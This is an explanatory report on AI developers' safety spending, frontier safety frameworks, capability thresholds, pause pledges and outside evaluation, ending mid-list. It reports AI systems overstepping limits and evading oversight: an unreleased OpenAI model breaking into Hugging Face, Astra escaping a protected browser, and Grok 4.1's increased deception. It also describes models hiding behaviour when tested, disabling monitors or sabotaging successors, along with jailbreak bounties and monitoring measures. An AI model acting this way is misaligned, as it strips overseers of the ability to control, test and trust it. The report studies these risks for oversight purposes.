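| Policy | Propose how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Policy | Propose ways for governments to influence the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
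| Alignment | Previous goal retired, no replacement yet | None |

The gap under alignment is surprising because Anthropic is so closely associated with alignment research. Until October, it had a goal about upholding Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic reported that it had kept the constitution public and up to date, and that all its recent system cards now included evidence from interpretability. But it had tested its own arguments for the model's alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company is now reconsidering which goals do most for alignment.

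Anthropic's roadmap probably contains more security and less research than the company's safety work as a whole. Anthropic chose the goals partly because a public deadline would help many departments coordinate. Better security requires many small improvements by people who report to different managers, so a deadline is useful there, while an interpretability team can carry on its research without one. The plan to record all critical AI development also serves alignment, because Anthropic wants to catch misbehaviour by AI systems as well as by human insiders.

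The log of changes is more useful than the list because it records a choice between two safety jobs. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its experimental "moonshot" security projects from 15 May to 30 September. It moved the resources to general security improvements, which it judged would do more for safety in the meantime. Every developer with a limited staff has to make such trade-offs, but they rarely do so publicly. The log also shows that the company finished an automated red-teaming system before its January 2027 deadline.

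Several of the remaining deadlines fall around the beginning of 2027. Anthropic considers this the earliest date at which its systems could plausibly fully automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI. This forecast seems to have influenced the timing of the company's safety work, and perhaps its choice of goals.

Anthropic's financial documents are less useful for learning how it divides its safety work. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the directors' legal duty to weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows the directors to spend money on safety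 at the expense of profit, but does not require them to spend any particular amount. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If so, the reason may be that the filing is written for prospective investors, who may not want to hear about costs that a company could avoid.

Mowshowitz also put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Taking 6% of that would not give a safety budget, because much of the computing power will serve customers, and the 6% describes one week of R&D.

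Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) groups the company's progress under five aims. Two are solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. The evidence of progress is partly results. For example, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. That is clearly valuable, but it does not show what resources the work took, and some of the work may have been ordinary use of a commercial product.

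### A proposed standard for disclosure

If every developer reported its computing power in the same categories, outsiders could compare the shares directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, propose a way to do this. They want governments and the public to be able to check whether companies have really slowed down, but their method would also give a rough figure for the computing power used in safety research.

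They illustrate it with a disclosure from an imaginary company. All the percentages below are invented.

| Category | What it includes | Invented share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for people who use the company's products | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Customer conversations that the company later uses to improve its models | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Checking use of the models for misuse | 4% |
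| Capabilities R&D | Any research or training that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, faults and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

Dean and Larsen deliberately draw a strict boundary between safety and capabilities R&D. Like Anthropic, they exclude work that benefits both from the safety share, because a company could otherwise get around a slowdown by relabelling its research. They admit that the boundary is hard to define precisely. Much of the research on human feedback, the largest group in the count of papers by Delaney and colleagues, would probably count as capabilities work. The hypothetical company could report 4% even if many of its staff considered themselves safety researchers.

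The same disclosure can also support very different statements about safety. Everything depends on what goes into the fraction.

| Counted as safety | Counted as the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D (4) | All computing power (100) | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D (4) | All R&D (68) | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and classifiers (8) | All computing power (100) | 8% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and classifiers (8) | All R&D and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

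A company's press office could correctly quote 11% and a critic 4%. Dividing by R&D alone, as Anthropic did in July, gives almost exactly Anthropic's estimate of 6%, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because Dean and Larsen made up the numbers.

To produce real figures, a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what kind of chip it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and then sort the jobs, using AI for some and people for others. It might publish the result every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then verify it. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

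The categories would still not show how a company divides its safety work, because alignment, interpretability and research on defences against misuse could all fall under non-capabilities R&D. But Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to appear. Readers could sort these by subject to get a rough estimate of the mix. If half the sampled projects were about interpretability, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Several disclosures in a row would narrow that range.

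Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method would fail against companies with strong reasons to cheat, and that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all computing power, the error could be larger than the imaginary company's entire share for non-capabilities research. An auditor could still confirm the kind of slowdown they have in mind, where capabilities research falls from about two thirds of computing power to a fifth, but might be unable to tell whether safety research had doubled or halved.

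## The dangers named in each developer's safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. In it, the company lists the dangers it prepares for, decides how capable a model must be before each one becomes serious, and states what it will do at that point. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023.

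These policies are good evidence of which severe dangers a company says it is concerned about, but they show little about how much effort it puts into them. Meta, for example, promises its Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work on risk, but gives no amounts.

### Which dangers each company covers

The first four rows of the table below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The other four come from METR's December 2025 summary, so they may miss later changes.

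| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under study, with some safeguards | Dropped in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, including large-scale scams | As part of loss of control | Yes | No |
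| xAI | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as "advanced autonomy" | Not listed |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The most surprising gap is Anthropic's lack of a threshold for cyberattacks. By mid-2026, its Mythos system had found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic nonetheless put sensitive cybersecurity filters on Fable 5, and its June 2026 proposal for regulating frontier developers lists offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). It also tested Mythos 5.1 against a threshold for harmful manipulation, another danger missing from its policy. Anthropic says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises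 most and deals with any further legal requirements in separate documents. A blank in the table is therefore weak evidence that a company does nothing about a danger.

Most of the frameworks cover loss of control, but the companies mean different things by it. Anthropic is concerned about AI systems that people rely on heavily, especially inside AI companies, where a model could sabotage the training or testing of its successors. Google DeepMind sets its threshold at a model that understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

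Meta focuses on how its staff could lose the means to control a model. They could become unable to judge its safety before release, perhaps because it can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then. They could also become unable to monitor it in use, if it disables its monitors or learns to evade them. This level of detail suggests that Meta thinks about more than content. Another entry, which may reflect Meta's experience with social platforms, treats large-scale fraud as a cyber risk. One of its examples is an AI that runs tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts with little human help.

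### Why some dangers are missing

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be a harm that people could not already cause without frontier AI. Its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

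A serious danger can still fail this test. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a list of research subjects, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without access to classified information. It dropped persuasion altogether, saying that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. OpenAI still forbids political manipulation with its products and investigates influence operations. Google DeepMind includes manipulation, but describes its threshold as exploratory and the research behind it as at an early stage.

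The same criteria exclude most everyday harms. A chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm can contribute to a death, but not to thousands at once. Meta uses four criteria much like OpenAI's and leaves harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly remedy, to its "other safety and integrity processes". Readers therefore can't tell from its framework whether Meta puts more into content integrity than into severe risks. A few frameworks are broader. According to METR, NVIDIA's lists large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation.

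Companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework influenced its criteria, and that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Laws in California and the European Union also now require such policies. Two companies may therefore list similar dangers without having independently reached the same view.

Microsoft has stated its priorities more explicitly in a draft code for how its models should behave, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of the article, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide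 development from 2027. The ranking fits the company's concern about advanced autonomy, but it doesn't show how Microsoft divides its safety work.

### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to see in practice, because in August 2026 the company had to apply its highest threshold for the first time, to Astra, a model it had not yet released.

OpenAI starts from a threat model for each danger and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also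 need them during development.

Staff then run automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

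OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further testing that led the company to rate Astra Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September. Astra was the first model to receive that rating. It scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material before, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

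The next step is to match safeguards to each way the harm could happen. OpenAI considered that a malicious user could direct Astra to attack someone, or that Astra could take harmful action nobody authorised. It trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorised action, OpenAI trained Astra to follow security restrictions and added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the model.

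The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can reject the advice. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI concluded that Astra was safe enough to release, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities available only to a small group of testers at first.

The 2025 framework was stricter than this on one point. In it, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, but some training and evaluation continued, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those requirements count as the Critical standard, which the framework had not described. OpenAI had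 also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The clearest pause that summer resulted from an accident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. Its account of these events includes evidence of how much effort it put into safety, which the frameworks lack. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it acknowledged great cost and delays to its research.

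### The same danger, different thresholds

Two companies can list the same danger but act on it at different points. For automated AI research, OpenAI sets its High threshold at a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches that threshold. Its Critical threshold is either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate.

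Anthropic has only one threshold here. A model crosses it if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the speed of progress with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient. Training would then become 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Progress would have doubled in speed if a single year brought the gain of two normal years, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

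A doubling is easier to reach than OpenAI's fivefold increase, although the companies measure from different starting points. Google DeepMind sets no number for its lower threshold, which requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made research dramatically faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasoned that this balance might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. A company could therefore depend heavily on automated research without reaching the threshold, as long as it still needed some of its human researchers.

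### Additions since 2025

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind was expanding the framework to include harmful manipulation and an exploratory approach to misalignment. In April 2026 the company combined misalignment with automated AI research and introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, so that it would begin to act earlier. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these thresholds but criticises the framework's continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

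Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second version added loss of control and changed the main test for whether a model is dangerous. The old test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model could avoid being classed as dangerous if criminals had some other way to do the same thing. Under the new test, a model usually counts as dangerous if it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

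### Weaker pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers.

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

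Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that helped with biological weapons would not trigger them unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise would apply if even one close rival had weak safeguards. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

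Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company might barely delay a dangerous technology. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and then nobody has to stop first. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing together with other developers, on terms that outsiders could verify. Nobody has yet defined what would trigger such a pause or who would oversee it.

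OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow competitors' behaviour to affect their own standards. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google attaches fewer conditions. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can take this as a reason to think its own release adds little risk.

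Meta used to promise to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The heading for that level is now "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The new text could therefore still require Meta to stop, but Meta decides what is acceptable.

Expert reviewers for the AI Safety Index described the retreat as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may affect how harshly they judge the change, but the companies' own documents confirm that Anthropic and Meta removed firmer promises.

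### How complete the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks with how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. It scores each company against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how the company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, how it reduces risk, and who makes and checks the decisions.

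Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
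| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore triple the median score without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because other industries provide examples to copy. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Nearly all scored close to zero on plans to find dangers nobody has thought of yet.

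Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had barely developed their measures against loss of control, and typically described open research questions instead. A company that adds loss of control to its framework may therefore be worried about the risk without yet knowing how to address it. The researchers also warn that judging risk by comparison with competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

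The researchers scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Their study came out before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta rewrote their frameworks in 2026. The more recent AI Safety Index gives Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The index's four indicators match the four parts in the table, so it is not surprising that Anthropic leads again, even after weakening its pledge to pause.

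The Index's evidence, which ends on 3 June 2026, includes no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Institute urged Mistral to publish a full framework. METR's December 2025 list has no framework from any of the four companies. The Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation in China rather than to their own safety leadership. A company may have an unpublished policy, since the European Union's code of practice has its signatories send frameworks to regulators.

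Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose safety controls to suit their own needs. That may be fair for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why a developer would have no framework, since Meta published its first while still releasing the weights of its Llama models.

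## Who tests models for dangerous capabilities: company teams and outside evaluators

A threshold in a safety framework has no effect until someone tests a model against it. Developers do most of this testing with their own staff, and they also invite outside evaluators, on terms that vary a good deal by company.

### How an evaluation runs

Testers start from a threat model, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon. Laboratory work often fails for reasons no textbook covers, so a model that can diagnose failed experiments might be dangerous. To measure this ability, OpenAI built a test with three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. It also collected scores from twelve scientists with PhDs to compare the model with experts. The scientist at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the system card for GPT-5.5.

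The testers then choose a version of the model. A model that refuses to answer scores badly whether or not it knows the answer, so they often want a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse. If the weights are closed, only the developer can supply one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies should test models both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what someone could do after stealing the weights or tricking the model into compliance. Results with safeguards indicate how well the safeguards work. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a company might be able to offer it safely through its own service, but releasing the weights would be unsafe.

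The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers give it software tools, more time to reason and several attempts at each task. The number of attempts greatly affects the result. If a model solves a hacking exercise in 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of twelve independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. OpenAI counted success in any of twelve attempts on one set of hacking exercises, while Anthropic reported the success rate for single attempts on another, so readers can't compare the two percentages directly. An evaluator who runs only a few attempts may underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

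Finally, the company has to decide what the results mean. Anthropic relied on two kinds of evidence other than its task-based tests to decide whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It had found no sustained doubling in the speed at which its models were improving. The executive responsible for its framework also judged, from talking to employees and observing their work, that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but they need the company's permission to watch its researchers at work.

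The company usually also decides whether to release the model. No outside evaluator can order a model's suspension, but governments sometimes intervene. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release.

### What the company teams test

The main in-house testers include Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, OpenAI's Preparedness team and their counterparts at Google DeepMind and Meta. The table gives each company's conclusions about one of its 2026 models. Google DeepMind sets its "alert level" below the actual threshold as an early warning.

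| Danger | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Needs strong safeguards, but below the higher of two thresholds | High | Below alert level | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| Cyberattack | Similar to the previous Opus model | High | Above alert level, below threshold | Moderate |
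| Automated AI research | Below threshold | Below High | Below alert level | Tested as part of loss of control |
| Scheming and loss of control | Risk "very low" | No evidence that it could escape or sabotage research | Below alert level | Moderate or lower |
| Manipulation | Would need substantial human direction | No tests reported | Below alert level | No tests reported |

These conclusions quickly become outdated. By September, OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical for cyberattacks. The range of subjects tested changes more slowly and is much the same at all four companies, so readers can learn little from it about how the companies' views of danger differ. Their testing methods differ more.

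Anthropic's work on scheming is especially detailed. The company tested whether Opus 4.7 could pursue a hidden task without a monitor noticing, reviewed records from the model's training, and watched how its employees used the model. It also considered eight ways a misaligned model could do serious damage. Two of these, sabotage at other AI developers and harm through major governments, arise because Anthropic sells the model to outsiders.

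OpenAI built some of its tests from problems its own researchers had faced. One uses 41 real bugs from research experiments, and another uses 20 obstacles that each delayed senior staff by at least a day. These tests probably show better than public puzzles whether a model could speed up OpenAI's research, but nobody outside the company could have written them.

Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate people by having participants talk to it and measuring whether their beliefs changed. The odds of a change were at most 3.6 times as high as with a non-AI source. At that maximum, if 20% of people changed their minds with the non-AI source, about 47% would with Gemini. The model had the same result as its predecessor and fell below the company's alert level, so it seems a model can be quite persuasive without reaching that level.

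Meta reported no manipulation tests for Muse Spark, which is surprising for a company that runs social networks. It did test the model's usefulness for large-scale fraud and scams, along with biological weapons, hacking and sabotage of AI research. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially contribute to a biological attack.

xAI tested less. Its most recent system card in the Index, for Grok 4.1, dates from November 2025. The company tested knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, as well as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but reported nothing on automated AI research. Grok 4.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor, and xAI assigned no level of risk to the model.

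The Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations in the documents for the DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral models it examined. Z.ai did report a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws in real software. Anthropic uses the same test to assess danger, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement rather than as safety evidence.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that the company was merging safety into its research organisation, so its in-house testers now work in a different structure. Testers who work closely with the people building a model may hear about problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to recommend a delay if they report to managers who want to release the model.

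### What outside evaluators can do

Six outside organisations appear often in discussions of these tests. METR studies how well AI systems work on their own, Apollo Research studies scheming, SecureBio covers biology and Irregular covers cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. The next table shows what they did for the same four models, or in related work with the same companies. It is based on evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026.

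| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Not named | Longer project on AI research and loss of control | Not named | Not named |
| Apollo Research | Not named | Scheming and deception | Named, subject not specified | Scheming and loss of control |
| SecureBio | Not named | Biology | Not named | Biology |
| Irregular | Not named | Cyberattack | Not named | Cyberattack |
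| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack and alignment | Cyberattack, biology and safeguards | Not named | Not named |
| US CAISI | Not named | Cyberattack, biology and safeguards | Not named | Not named |

Google DeepMind also used the security companies Dreadnode and Vaultis. Meta named eight outside organisations, but some of them, including Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design, acted more as consultants than examiners. These four helped Meta with threat models, the design of biological tests and the interpretation of results. Their help may well have improved Meta's own tests, but an organisation that helps design a test is less independent when it checks the results.

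Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The Institute found no public mention of such tests for the DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral models, and xAI's system card did not specify any.

The terms matter as much as the names:

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | Pre-release versions, including the model's full reasoning | Helpful-only version, with visible reasoning if needed | Model without the filters for the evaluator's subject | Helpful-only version |
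| Longest continuous access | Not disclosed | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not disclosed |
| Payment | Not disclosed | Offers fees and free use of its models; some evaluators decline the fee | Pays for evaluators' time | Not disclosed |
| Publication | Allowed after company review, with possible redactions | Pre-release findings need approval; later tests of the public model do not | Company publishes its own summary | Rights not disclosed |
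| Tests finished before broad use inside the company | Not disclosed | No | Not disclosed | Yes |

Outside evaluators have better access than in March 2025, when Bowen and colleagues found that they mostly tested models with the safeguards still in place. OpenAI and Meta now provide helpful-only versions. Google DeepMind offers more limited access. It switches off a model's external filters, but the model can still refuse questions if it learned to do so in training, and an evaluator might mistake a refusal for an inability to answer.

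The effect of payment on evaluators' independence is harder to judge. OpenAI says fees never depend on the findings. It reported no financial ties or significant commercial dependency for METR and the two government bodies, but did not say the same for Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. It said none of the six had governance ties to it. Google DeepMind says it checks each evaluator's independence and that its payments are unconditional. An evaluator that hopes for more work from the same client could be cautious even if its fee is unconditional.

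OpenAI's right to approve pre-release findings could also weaken an evaluation. In one case, METR published its findings after OpenAI reviewed them, and noted that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. Readers of a system card may therefore see only a short summary whose final wording the company chose.

Companies could also learn too much about the evaluators' tests. If a developer keeps the test questions, they could end up in its training data and make its next model look better or safer than it is. Google DeepMind says it does not log what evaluators enter or what its models answer. OpenAI offers to delete such records on request, when technically possible.

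The timing of OpenAI's outside tests leaves a larger gap. OpenAI said evaluators finished after broad internal deployment, which the survey defines as many teams in the company having the model for normal use. Even a perfect outside test could not have prevented harm from internal use before the test was finished. Meta said its outside tests finished before broad internal deployment. The Institute overlooks Meta's answer in its commentary and describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave no answer, so OpenAI's practice may be common.

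Companies also pay members of the public to find flaws, and the rewards give some indication of what worries them. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably gets around its biological safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on GPT-5.5. Google pays its top reward, $20,000, for making its main products take rogue actions. Meta's programme pays up to $30,000 but focuses on privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data. xAI's programme excludes harmful model behaviour.

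### Why OpenAI ranks first

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment in the Summer 2026 Index, with OpenAI in the lead. The Future of Life Institute attributes that lead to a broader set of evaluations and a more varied group of outside testers. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and automated research, but reviewers noted its "minimal external footprint". Google DeepMind was slightly behind on the detail of its reports.

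OpenAI's testing is broad more in the number of tests and testers than in the range of dangers covered. It reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered all five subjects in the first table. Someone who cared most about the range of dangers could reasonably rank Anthropic or Google DeepMind first. The evidence also ends in June, before Anthropic expanded its work with outsiders.

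The Index separately assesses whether an independent expert checked the company's own evaluations, and found no mention of such a check for any of the nine flagship models. The expert would judge whether the company ran its tests properly, chose hard enough ones and drew justified conclusions, rather than run new tests. Reviewers also criticised other gaps, including the lack of controlled trials measuring how much these models help people cause harm.

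### Access and independence

The best argument for in-house testing is that company staff have more access to the model. They can test many versions during training, examine the data and see how colleagues use the model. They can also repeat a test the next day if something looks wrong, whereas an outsider with two or three weeks may have to move on. Outside evaluators also have limited capacity. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly because it had limited staff time and had prioritized its longer project with OpenAI.

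Secrecy is another reason to test in-house. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about training and computing power, are commercially sensitive. These concerns justify limiting what is published more than they justify excluding a trusted evaluator. OpenAI has shown the UK AI Security Institute unpublished details of its safeguards, including the monitoring system's design and the monitoring models' reasoning. This helped the evaluators look for weaknesses that ordinary users would struggle to find.

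The main argument for outside evaluators is about incentives. A company that tests its own model both designs and grades the test, and a bad result could delay a valuable product. It may choose easy conditions or play down an alarming result without anyone intending to deceive. Company teams do sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions, as Meta's did about Muse Spark and OpenAI's did about Astra. But the public can't learn from those cases how often a team missed a danger or lost an argument with managers.

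Outside evaluators have loyalties and blind spots too. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. Such ties could influence which dangers evaluators focus on, though they would not obviously make evaluators lenient, since people who worry about catastrophe have little reason to hide evidence of it. The outside tests listed for these four models concentrate on weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control and safeguards. None specifically covers suicide or harm to children, and one Index reviewer called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

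### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but is employed by someone else. In principle, this combines an employee's access with an outsider's independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late. By then, a misaligned model may already have worked inside the company, perhaps on its own successor. Such a test also leaves out the procedures around the model, including whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested.

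Apollo uses the Hugging Face incident as an example. The dangerous behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports its point about timing.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) explains what such an evaluator would check. Apollo is concerned with subversion, by which it means a model undermining the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. It wants a developer to be able to support four claims:

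- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
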